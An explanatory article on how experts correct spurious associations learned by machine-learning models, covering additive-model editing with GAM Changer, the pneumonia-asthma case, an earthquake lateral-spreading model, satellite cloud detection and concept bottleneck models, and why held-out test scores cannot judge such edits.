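# Correcting what a trained model has learned: expert edits to machine-discovered patterns, and how to check them

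## What it means to correct a learned association

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Given thousands of hospital records, each with the patient's outcome attached, a training procedure can find patterns linking the records to the outcomes faster than people can. Some of these patterns are new and useful, but others conflict with better evidence. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) gives a stock example. Because photographs mostly show cows on pasture, an image classifier can come to associate cows with grass, which misleads it when a cow is on a beach.

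A link like this between an input pattern and an output, acquired by the model from its training data, is a *learned association*. It is a *spurious association* if it holds in the training data but fails or misleads where people will use the model. Researchers also use the terms shortcut, confounder and Clever Hans behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the last term to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces.

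An *edit* is a deliberate change to one learned association, meant to leave the rest of the model unchanged. An *override* is an edit made because an expert has evidence that outweighs the pattern in the training data.

### How a model acquires associations

Training is a search for numbers. A model contains adjustable numbers, its *weights*, and the training procedure changes them until the model's answers on the training examples come as close as possible to the known labels. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, write this as

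θ̂ = arg min Σ L(x, y; θ)

Here x is an input, y its label, and L the *loss*, a penalty for wrong answers. The sum runs over every pair (x, y) in the training data D, and the search runs over every setting θ of the weights within the range Θ that the designer allows. The formula scores only the model's answers, not how the model arrives at them.

The simplest models relevant here are additive, and a person can read directly what they have learned. An additive model computes its prediction as a sum, β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, with one term for each input, such as age or temperature. Each f is a *shape function*, a curve that turns one input into a contribution to the prediction. A person can plot the curve for age and redraw any stretch they disagree with, without changing the curve for temperature.

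A neural network is harder to read. It passes its input through a series of *layers*, each of which combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and outputs new numbers. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its *activations*. A *feature* is any property of the input that the model uses. In a table of patients, it may be a column. In an image network, it may be a pattern of activations that appears whenever the picture contains a wheel, even though nobody told the network to look for wheels or labelled the pattern. The same weights usually serve many features at once, which is the main reason it is difficult to edit one feature without affecting others.

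Models often learn the wrong feature, partly because several rules can fit the training data equally well. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. People use shape, but the network learned position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, training also tends to favour associations that are easier to learn and those that are less noisy in the training data. For example, a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray is a much cleaner signal than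 the early signs of a disease.

### Three faults that call for different remedies

Some suspicious patterns are accidents of *noise or too few examples*. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets physicians redraw the curves of an additive model. One physician used it to edit a model that was trained on the records of 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis. The model's curve for body temperature had a peak of risk at about 96°F and a series of small dips between 104 and 105.5°F. There is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. The physician smoothed out both the peak and the dips, which more data would probably also have removed.

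Other patterns come from *how people collected the data*. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. More scans from the same hospitals would not have helped. The remedy is to collect the data differently or to break the link between token and diagnosis.

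Other patterns are *true but wrong for the intended use*. Waterbirds really do appear on water more often than landbirds do, so even a perfectly representative sample of the world's birds would contain that correlation. It is spurious only because the person who set the task wants the model to judge the bird. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the right feature to use. The best-known medical case is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had treated them sooner and more intensively. The sepsis curve may contain a similar effect. It dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because physicians were holding off treatment while they waited to see whether a fever drug worked. More data of the same kind makes the problem worse by reinforcing the pattern, so someone has to decide what the model is for.

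Experts can't always tell which fault they are looking at. Wang and colleagues also edited a pneumonia model in which the predicted risk of death dropped sharply for patients over 100, to the level of people 30 years younger. The drop might come from a few outliers, or it might be real, if people who live that long have a constitution that helps them recover. The researchers say that finding out would take further causal experiments. The physicians raised the predicted risk anyway, because they thought withholding care from a very old patient would do more harm than giving too much. An override can therefore rest on a judgement about which error is worse, without proof that the pattern is false.

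Experts also disagree about whether to change a pattern. In the same study, seven data scientists looked at a loan model in which the predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income. Five found the pattern sensible, since people without debts have little experience of loans. Two of the five still flattened it, and one explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." A third kept it, and a fourth would not change it without asking a finance expert.

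### Where a person can intervene

Chen and colleagues sort corrections by which part of the training formula they change: the data D, the loss L or the allowed weights Θ. Suppose a public official wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. A practitioner can add or remove training examples until the data show this pattern, add a penalty for models that violate it, or restrict the search to models that satisfy it. A practitioner can also change the features inside a network or its final output. These five kinds of correction differ in how much of what the model learned they preserve.

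Changing the training data and retraining makes the model learn from scratch, so it can relearn everything useful, but this controls what it learns only indirectly. Santurkar and colleagues point out that models pick up unintended rules even from carefully curated data. Retraining can also alter associations that nobody meant to change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports that models with equally good test scores behaved differently under other conditions, even though they differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random starting point.

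Changing the *training objective* usually means adding a penalty, so that the loss becomes L + λR, where R measures the unwanted behaviour and λ sets the penalty's weight. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, by Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, starts from an already trained image model and penalises its sensitivity to regions that are irrelevant according to an expert's description. Every batch also includes ordinary training images so that the model does not forget what it knew. The weight λ needs to be chosen carefully. On a test with handwritten digits, accuracy rose with λ up to a point and then collapsed because the penalty outweighed the original loss.

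A person can also edit the model's *internal features*. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of language-processing systems, describes a method that disables the learned features people judge irrelevant and then retrains the model on the remaining ones. This keeps every other feature the model found, but loses any legitimate use the disabled features had.

Editing the *weights* directly preserves the most of what the model has learned, at least in principle. In an additive model, each feature's contribution is separate, so an editor can change one without affecting the others, and can also preserve fine detail within a single curve. In the sepsis model, risk wobbled upward as a child's breathing rate rose above normal. Replacing the curve with a straight line would have removed the wobbles, but also a plateau that the physician recognised as meaningful, because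 moderately fast breathing often comes from asthma or bronchiolitis rather than sepsis. The physician instead made the smallest change that kept the curve from dipping, which preserved the plateau. A neural network's weights don't separate in this way, so an edit has to be tested to see whether it changed anything else.

Last, one can leave the model unchanged and correct its *final output*, for example with a rule against sending any patient with asthma home based on the model's score. The model keeps everything it has learned, including the fault, and the rule catches only the cases its author foresaw.

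### Efficacy, generality and specificity

Three measures describe how well an edit works. *Efficacy* is whether the edit changes the model's answer in the case it was made for. *Generality* is whether the change carries over to rewordings, related cases and consequences. *Specificity* is whether everything the edit should not affect stays the same.

The terms efficacy, generality and specificity come from work on language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited a model so that it would place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, a deliberately false fact that the model could not have learned in training. Efficacy means that the model now completes the original sentence with "Paris". Generality means that it also does so when the sentence is reworded, and one might also ask that it name France as the country. Specificity means that it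 still places Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle. One of their tests used 10,000 records, each with a fact to edit, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact.

Whether an edit counts as successful depends on how strictly it is scored. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives a common definition under which an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if their probabilities are only 3% and 2%. Specificity is also easy to overstate. The usual check is to ask the model about a neighbouring subject, such as the Louvre after an edit to the Eiffel Tower, but the same paper found that a single edit can significantly damage such answers when the prompt also mentions the edited subject.

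There is a tradeoff between specificity and generality. An edit that changes only one sentence has perfect specificity but no generality, while one that spreads widely will also change some cases it should have left alone.

### Why held-out data cannot judge an override

Models are usually tested on *held-out data*, which are examples kept back during training. This is a good way to detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they cannot reveal a spurious association that runs through the whole source. In the stars-and-moons task, as Geirhos and colleagues note, no test with the old positions can show whether a model has learned the rule about shape or the rule about position.

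The test is less reliable for an override, because it can count against a good correction. Suppose an image model sorts scans into two equally common classes. A marker on the scan, such as a tag, agrees with the correct label in 95% of the held-out images, while the other features alone give 88% accuracy. The model simply follows the marker, so an expert edits it to ignore the marker and use the other features. The edit lowers accuracy on the held-out images from 95% to 88%. At a new site where the marker is uninformative and the other features work as well as before, the same edit raises accuracy from 50% to 88%.

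| | Held-out test | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the marker | 95% | 50% |
| Edited model | 88% | 88% |
| Effect of the edit | −7 points | +38 points |

Someone who looks only at the held-out test would see a loss of 7 points and reject an edit that would gain 38 points in use. Training also favours the marker. If the marker and the other features err independently, they disagree on 15.8% of the training images, with the marker right on 11.4% and the other features right on 4.4%, so a model does best on those data by following the marker. D'Amour and colleagues describe a real case, a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. A model would need to use the ink to get the best possible test score, because the ink reflects the doctor's judgement, but the ink would be missing in use.

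Where the marker keeps working, the edit lowers accuracy by 7 points. If a share p of future scans comes from such places, the unedited model scores 50 + 45p per cent overall, and it is more accurate than the edited one once p exceeds about 84%. An override is thus partly a prediction about where people will use the model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in two models that answer questions about images. As their extra training included more cases with misleading correlations, the models improved on such cases and got worse on ordinary ones.

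An edit sometimes barely changes a model's test score. The edit for patients over 100 lowered the pneumonia model's accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in 5,000, and nobody could judge from that figure whether the edit was wise. Models with the same score can also rely on different patterns. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compares two accurate classifiers on a task about glasses and finds that they use different features and have quite distinct spurious patterns. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, scores on familiar data do not reliably predict which model will do best on other data.

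One remedy is to split the held-out data by whether the marker predicts the correct label. In the invented case, it does so for 950 of 1,000 images and fails for the other 50. The unedited model gets all of the 950 right and none of the 50, while the edited model, if its errors are unrelated to the marker, gets 88% of each group right. This comparison reveals the fault, but it requires someone who already suspects the marker and has enough exceptions to count. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the validation data held just two examples of each such minority group. A model that guesses between two classes gets both right a quarter of the time, so a search through many settings will easily find one that scores well by chance. The corrected models' validation scores did overestimate their later test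 performance, and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings.

The other remedy is to test at a new site, which works if that site lacks the marker, but this is not a safe assumption. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested question-answering models on datasets from other sources. They found that some of these datasets revealed known spurious associations less well than a plain test on the original source, partly because the datasets shared those associations.

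A drop in the held-out score doesn't show that the expert was right. If the marker had been a real sign of disease that the expert failed to recognise, deleting it would have lowered the score by the same 7 points on the same test. Telling a sound correction from a mistaken one takes other evidence. One data scientist who tried GAM Changer worried that anyone with access to the model could now add whatever relationship they liked. For every correction, it therefore matters what evidence someone had for overruling the model and how they checked the edit.

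## The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models predicted each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Outpatient care costs less and is safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project and used one of its datasets to build a model that experts can correct by hand.

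The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The team also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had probably admitted most of these patients immediately,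 some straight to intensive care, and people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster. Neither account includes measurements of how quickly or intensively hospitals treated these patients, so the explanation rests on the doctors' judgement.

The pattern was dangerous for the planned use. A model that rates asthma patients as low-risk might lead doctors to send them home, where they would not get the care that had made their risk low.

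### Why the team rejected the neural networks

The team assumed that if the rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, the neural networks had learned it too. It knew it could try to repair the networks by retraining them without asthma patients, removing asthma from the inputs, or relabeling the asthma patients in the training data as deaths, although relabeling would confuse receiving intensive care with dying.

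The team was more worried that the networks might have learned other such patterns that nobody could see. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment. A network could then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known to correct it. The team therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could fix this by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

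The 2015 study suggests the team was right to worry. The new model, whose terms people could inspect, also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason as with asthma. The rule-based system had not revealed either pattern. Caruana believes the neural networks of the 1990s had learned such patterns without anyone noticing.

### An accurate model that people can read

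Caruana and colleagues used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Each record has 46 features, including age, asthma, blood tests and findings from a chest X-ray. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

Their main model is a *generalized additive model* with some added terms for pairs of inputs. Its formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

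Here p is the predicted probability of death. The left side is the *log-odds*, a scale on which 0 means a 50% risk and negative numbers mean risks below 50%. β₀ is a baseline that applies to everyone, and each fⱼ is the shape function for one input. These functions can take any shape that fits the data, whereas in logistic regression they must be straight lines.

Each fᵢⱼ depends on two inputs together, and a person can view it as a heat map. In the term for age and cancer, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but among cancer patients it is highest for the youngest, perhaps because cancers that begin in childhood differ from those that begin later. Separate curves for age and cancer could not represent this difference. The pneumonia model has 46 single-input curves and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

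*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes how a model of this kind, now usually called an *explainable boosting machine*, learns its curves. Training starts by giving every case the same score. The procedure then takes one input, such as age, and fits a very small decision tree (a few yes-or-no questions about that input) to the remaining errors. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the score, then does the same for each of the other inputs, and repeats the whole cycle up to thousands of times. Because each tree uses only one input, the trees for age add up to a single curve for age. Afterwards, the procedure looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error.

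The table gives each method's AUC on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard for people to read.

| Method | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
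| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The differences on the pneumonia data are small, but the readable models did at least as well as the opaque ones. Caruana and colleagues did not include a neural network in this comparison. Neural networks in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same dataset, and Caruana describes the additive model as just as accurate as those networks.

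The curves also contain detail that experts had missed. For the original project, medical experts divided continuous inputs into ranges, such as ages 40–54 and 55–63, because some methods could not handle the raw numbers. When Caruana and colleagues trained the additive model on these ranges, its AUC dropped by about 0.01. This is a reason to edit a faulty curve and keep the rest, rather than replace the whole model with textbook rules.

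### Changing the asthma term

An editor who wants to delete one curve needs to know that its height means something. Without further rules, it doesn't. Someone could add 1 to the whole age curve and subtract 1 from β₀ without changing any prediction, but deleting the age curve would then shift every patient's score by a different amount than before. Caruana and colleagues avoid this by *centring* the terms. They shift each curve up or down until its average over the training patients is zero, and adjust β₀ to compensate. Deleting a centred curve leaves the average score where it was, so the remaining terms need no adjustment. (The average predicted probability can still move slightly, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is not a straight line.)

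Suppose the model gives asthma patients a term of −0.3. With a death rate of about 10%, the baseline is about −2.2. The table shows how two possible edits would affect an asthma patient whose other terms add up to zero and a much sicker one whose risk would be 50% without the asthma term.

| Asthma term | Score of the average patient | Risk of the average patient | Risk of the sicker patient |
|---|---|---|---|
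| −0.3 (as learned) | −2.5 | 7.6% | 42.6% |
| 0 (deleted) | −2.2 | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| +0.3 (reversed) | −1.9 | 13.0% | 57.4% |

If a hospital admitted every patient with a predicted risk above 9%, it would send the average asthma patient home using the original model but admit them using either edited version. Neither edit requires retraining the model, and both leave predictions for patients without asthma almost unchanged.

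Deleting the asthma term slightly changes the predictions for patients without asthma, because the term has a value for them too. If 10% of patients have asthma and their value is −0.3, centring gives the other 90% a value of about +0.03, which they lose when the editor deletes the term. Reversing the sign for asthma patients alone raises the average score over all patients by 0.06, unless the editor lowers β₀ by the same amount.

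Deleting the asthma term, which sets it to 0, gives asthma patients an average risk, but doctors believe their risk without prompt treatment is above average. The training data can't show how far above, because they mostly record asthma patients who got prompt treatment. An expert who wants a positive value such as +0.3 therefore has to get it from another source. When Wang and colleagues edited the same model with a physician, they set the effect of having asthma to zero. They called this a conservative step in the right direction and said further experiments would have to show whether the risk should be higher.

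Some users shouldn't edit the term at all. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that predicts deaths to set prices and reserve money for survivors' future care. Asthma patients will presumably keep receiving fast treatment, so the insurer should expect fewer of them to die, and the unedited model gives it a better forecast. In the illustration above, predicting a risk of 13.0% when the true figure is 7.6% would overstate expected deaths among these patients by about 70%. A hospital and an insurer could therefore need different versions of one term in the same trained model. The insurer needs to know what will happen if care continues as before, while the hospital needs to know what would happen if it withheld that care.

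### Editing curves with GAM Changer

Caruana and colleagues showed that experts could edit an additive model, but editing still required writing code. GAM Changer, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, lets a physician edit such a model in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, draw a straight line between its ends, level it with its left or right edge, or set it to zero. The user can also have the selected part adjusted so that it never falls, or never rises, while changing it as little as possible. If four neighbouring steps of a curve have the scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the third breaks the upward trend. When each step has the same number of patients, GAM Changer replaces the middle two scores with their average, 0.4. If the step at 0.5 has three times as many patients as the one at 0.3, both become 0.45, because the average is weighted by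 the number of patients.

The tool recalculates the model's accuracy after every edit, either for all the patients loaded into it or for a chosen group. The group score is useful for narrow edits, which can barely change the overall score. The edit for patients over 100 had little effect on the pneumonia model's overall accuracy, but among the 28 patients it affected, the model wrongly predicted death for two more than before. Another panel compares the affected patients with everyone else. In this case, it showed that they were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

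GAM Changer also records each edit with a timestamp and a note in which the user can explain the reason. Users can return to any earlier version, and they must review and confirm every edit before saving the model. One data scientist who tried the tool thought this record would help when writing documentation for auditors.

The team also edited the age curve, where the predicted probability of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. Caruana and colleagues had already noticed a jump around that age and suggested that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump might be an artefact, since the estimates for this age group are uncertain. Wang and colleagues replaced the curve from 81 to 87 with a straight line so that patients just below the jump would not miss out on care.

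In the sepsis model, predicted risk rose as blood pressure fell below the normal level for a child's age, but began to decline once pressure was more than 15 points below normal. This contradicts clinical knowledge, because very low pressure is a warning sign. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the data loaded into the tool were more than 20 points below normal, and many of those readings were probably errors. The physician levelled the curve so that the predicted risk stayed high for all of them. Some faulty readings would then cause false alarms, but the physician preferred that to missing a child with sepsis. For the same reason, the team left unchanged a suspicious rise in risk at very high blood pressure.

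These decisions reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does in a given setting. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because a false positive does more harm than a false negative there. Most of their larger edits to the pneumonia and sepsis models raise some patients' predicted risk. Each edit is easy to defend by itself, but together they push a hospital towards treating more people, even though the pneumonia project aimed to reduce unnecessary admissions. The researchers planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital, but their paper includes no results from its use on patients.

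The seven data scientists in the same study disagreed about direct editing as well as the loan curve described earlier. One considered it more "objective" to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, while two others found direct editing natural because they already revised their models with domain experts. All seven had found counterintuitive patterns in their own work, and some had to remove them. Lenders, for example, have to explain their decisions to applicants, which they can't do sensibly if the curve makes no sense. The usual remedies, such as dropping a whole feature because part of its curve looked wrong, were cruder than GAM Changer.

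### An edit that made an earthquake model less accurate

Hsiao and colleagues ran a more thorough test, editing several terms at once and measuring the result on held-out data. Their model predicts *lateral spreading*, in which an earthquake makes wet, loose ground behave like a liquid and slide sideways. The data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, including 3,055 where the ground moved at least 0.3 metres during the 2011 earthquake. The model uses groundwater depth, shaking strength, elevation, distance to the nearest river and slope.

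The learned curve for groundwater lowers the predicted chance of spreading where the water lies less than 0.7 metres below the surface. Physics implies the opposite, because shallow groundwater soaks more of the soil that can liquefy. Only 21 sites in the training data had such shallow water, and two of them (10%) spread, compared with 42% of all sites. The term that combines groundwater with shaking had a similar fault. It lowered the prediction for sites with both shallow water and very strong shaking, where two of 35 had spread. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that these sites stayed in place because of a factor missing from the model's data, such as soil type.

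The researchers repaired the groundwater curve by reading off its value at 100 evenly spaced depths and discarding the points below 0.7 metres and between 1.0 and 1.5 metres, which contradicted physics. They then replaced the original with a smooth S-shaped curve fitted to the remaining points. An S-shaped curve can only rise or only fall, and it levels off at both ends, so extreme inputs can't dominate the prediction. They did the same for the shaking curve. The S-shape fitted the curve for distance to the river badly, so they drew a step by hand instead. Ground near a river can slide towards the open side of the bank, so they expected the risk to drop sharply beyond a certain distance.

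The terms for pairs of inputs needed a separate repair because they would otherwise have kept the old pattern. Each term is a 30 by 30 grid of scores. For each pair of edited inputs, Hsiao and colleagues built a second grid by adding the two new curves together and rescaling the result to the range of the original. Using this grid everywhere would have erased everything the model had learned about how the two inputs interact, so they replaced a score only where the two grids differed by more than 40% of the original range. In the grid for groundwater and shaking, this replaced about 12% of the scores. They also tried measuring the difference relative to each original score, but this mostly replaced scores close to zero and left the faulty region in place.

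They did not edit the elevation terms, although one of them influenced the original model more than any other term. Elevation has no clear physical effect on spreading and may stand in for soil type or closeness to a river, so no one could say what its curve should look like.

The edits lowered accuracy on the test sites from 80% to 75%, and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. False alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of all test sites, while missed cases fell slightly, from 13.2% to 12.8%. The edited model corrected 56 of the original model's mistakes but made 109 new ones.

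One of the new mistakes was at a site 90 metres from a river, where the ground did not spread despite strong shaking. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because its term for river distance and shaking contributed −3.7 to the score, in effect treating strong shaking near a river as protective. After the edit, the same term contributed +3.2, and the model wrongly predicted spreading. Hsiao and colleagues still prefer the edited model at this site because the way it uses distance and shaking is consistent with physics, and they argue that the original was right for the wrong reason.

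They may be right, but their results can't show whether they are. A lower score on data from the same earthquake is only weak evidence against an override, for the reasons given in the previous section, and it isn't evidence for one. If the shallow-water sites stayed in place because of their soil, the original curve was a crude substitute for soil data. In that case it would mislead anyone who applied it where the soil is different, but within Christchurch it carried real information that the edit removed. A test on another earthquake could show which effect is larger, but the study doesn't include one. Adding soil type to the inputs might remove the conflict, since groundwater would no longer have to stand in for it.

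### Editing a model towards a different task

Editing can also adapt a model to a task that lacks good training data. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) wanted to find *overshooting tops* in satellite images. These are domes of cloud that strong updrafts push above the flat top of a thunderstorm, and they often accompany severe weather such as hail and tornadoes. The researchers had no images with the domes marked, but they had radar-based labels for convection, the rising air that produces storms, which covers a much larger area than the domes. They trained an additive model to find convection, then edited its curves so that it would find the domes instead.

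The model has three inputs for each point in an image: brightness, cloud temperature and the roughness of the cloud's texture. The brightness curve had an odd spike at dark values. The researchers first guessed that the spike came from the shadows of overshooting tops, which would have made it useful. When they checked the images, they found it came from small, low clouds and other dark areas, so they flattened it. They also changed the texture curve so that slight roughness counted against an overshooting top and strong roughness counted more heavily in favour of one. They left the temperature curve and all three pair terms unchanged. Two of the pair terms raise the score of dark areas that are also rough or cold, so the edited model can still find an overshooting top in shadow.

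After the edits, the model detected 14.4% of the points labelled as convection, up from 7.0%. The share of its detections that matched a label fell slightly, from 51.9% to 48.7%. The Heidke skill score, which compares a forecast with random guessing, rose from 0.119 to 0.216.

These figures are weak evidence that the edits worked, because they measure how well the model finds convection, which the edits were meant to stop it from doing. A perfect detector of overshooting tops would miss most of the labelled points. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on example images, where the edited model picked out several domes but also made some clear mistakes. The edited model also marks more than twice as many points as the original, about 63,000 compared with 29,000. Lowering the original model's detection threshold would also have found more convection. The researchers don't compare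 the edits with this alternative, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the new curve shapes.

They also found that too much editing made the model worse. Someone who keeps adjusting curves to fix particular images can overfit, just as a training procedure can. They recommend using only the training data for the first round of edits, then checking a separate set of images. They also recommend avoiding major changes based on any single example.

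### Where a deleted effect can survive

Deleting the asthma term removes only the treatment effect captured by that term. The same effect probably also appears in the terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain. If the chronic lung disease term were −0.2, an otherwise average patient with asthma and chronic lung disease would still have a predicted risk of 8.3% after the edit, below the 10.0% for a patient with neither. Caruana and colleagues recommend investigating these other terms and then removing or editing them in the same way, but someone has to recognise each affected term first.

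The training procedure can also divide one effect between inputs that tend to occur together. If many asthma patients wheeze, for example, the model can store part of the benefit of their fast treatment in the term for wheezing. An editor looking at the wheezing curve would see a small dip with no obvious connection to asthma. Pair terms can also hold part of an effect, as the earthquake model showed. Hsiao and colleagues checked for this with SHAP, a method that estimates an input's total contribution to each prediction, including its part in the pair terms. After their edits, stronger shaking consistently raised the predicted likelihood of spreading. This check covers every term that contains the edited input, but not other inputs correlated with it. None of these studies measures how much of a deleted effect remains elsewhere in the model.

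Removing asthma from the data before training makes the problem worse, because the model will use related features as substitutes. Suppose half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 5% of those who don't, and that asthma lowers the score by 0.3 while wheezing by itself has no effect. A model trained without the asthma column will give wheezing a term of roughly −0.3 × (0.50 − 0.05), or about −0.14. Asthma patients who wheeze still get a lower predicted risk, and so do people who wheeze for other reasons. Caruana's *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* therefore recommends keeping the problematic features during training, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing the terms afterwards. The asthma column then absorbs as much of the asthma effect as possible, so deleting its term removes that part of the effect.

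Retraining after an edit carries the same risk, because the remaining terms can adjust and take over what the editor removed. In the pneumonia model, other terms could bring back the asthma effect. Sometimes, though, people want the terms to adjust. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained an additive model to imitate a neural network that adjusts a wind farm's output to help balance the electricity grid. One term made the farm keep overproducing if it had already overproduced in the current quarter-hour, which makes no sense when the surplus comes from a forecasting error. The team replaced the term, kept only effects that an expert could justify, and trained a new model with them. In simulations with real data, the average cost of imbalances was €0.63 per megawatt in each quarter-hour, compared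 with €0.36 for the full model and €3.22 with no control. Retraining suited this case because the team wanted the best controller it could build from the approved terms.

### Inputs that people can read

All of these edits depend on inputs the editor understands. A doctor knows what the curve for age should look like, and an engineer knows how groundwater behaves. Even then, a model can have too many curves to check. The readmission model has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, or looking only at those that matter most for a particular patient, which are often fewer than 100. These methods make individual predictions understandable, but a harmful pattern in a rare condition could rank low and go unnoticed for years.

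Images are harder, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. Mitchell and colleagues had to turn their satellite images into three readable numbers before they could use an additive model, and they concede that the result is less accurate than more complex methods. From these numbers alone, the model confuses overshooting tops with other storm features that are just as cold, bright and rough. Editing the curves can't separate two things that have the same inputs, and when the researchers reduced the influence of temperature or texture, the model missed more of the real overshooting tops. They would have to add another measurement, such as the height of the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere.

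## Knee X-rays and other models with human-readable intermediate steps

One way to let an expert correct an image model is to train a neural network to turn each image into findings a doctor would recognise, then predict the outcome from those findings alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this for knee arthritis in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model scores ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and uses the scores to predict how severe the arthritis is. The layer that holds the scores for these human-readable concepts is called a *concept bottleneck*.

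### From image to findings to severity

The model has two stages:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the X-ray, g is a large network that turns it into ten scores, and f is a small network that turns the scores into a predicted severity, ŷ. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can replace the bone spur score, and f then recalculates the severity.

The data came from a long-running study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and covered the 4,172 patients with basic demographic and clinical records. Radiologists had graded each knee and recorded their findings. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades because they could not be distinguished using the recorded findings, so the merged scale runs from 0 to 3.

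They trained the two stages in three ways. In *independent* training, g learns to predict findings from images, while f learns to predict severity from the findings that radiologists recorded. In use, f receives g's imperfect scores, which it was not trained on. In *sequential* training, f learns from g's scores, so it can adapt to g's usual mistakes. In *joint* training, both stages learn together by minimising the error in severity plus λ times the error in the findings. A small λ lets the network distort its findings if that helps it predict severity.

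The table compares these models with a standard network that has no named findings. The knee error is roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades, with large misses counting more. In the second task, the model identifies 200 bird species from photographs by first predicting 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

| Training | Knee error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
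| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees, but it did on birds. Knees suit this approach because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the list covers most of what the model has to predict.

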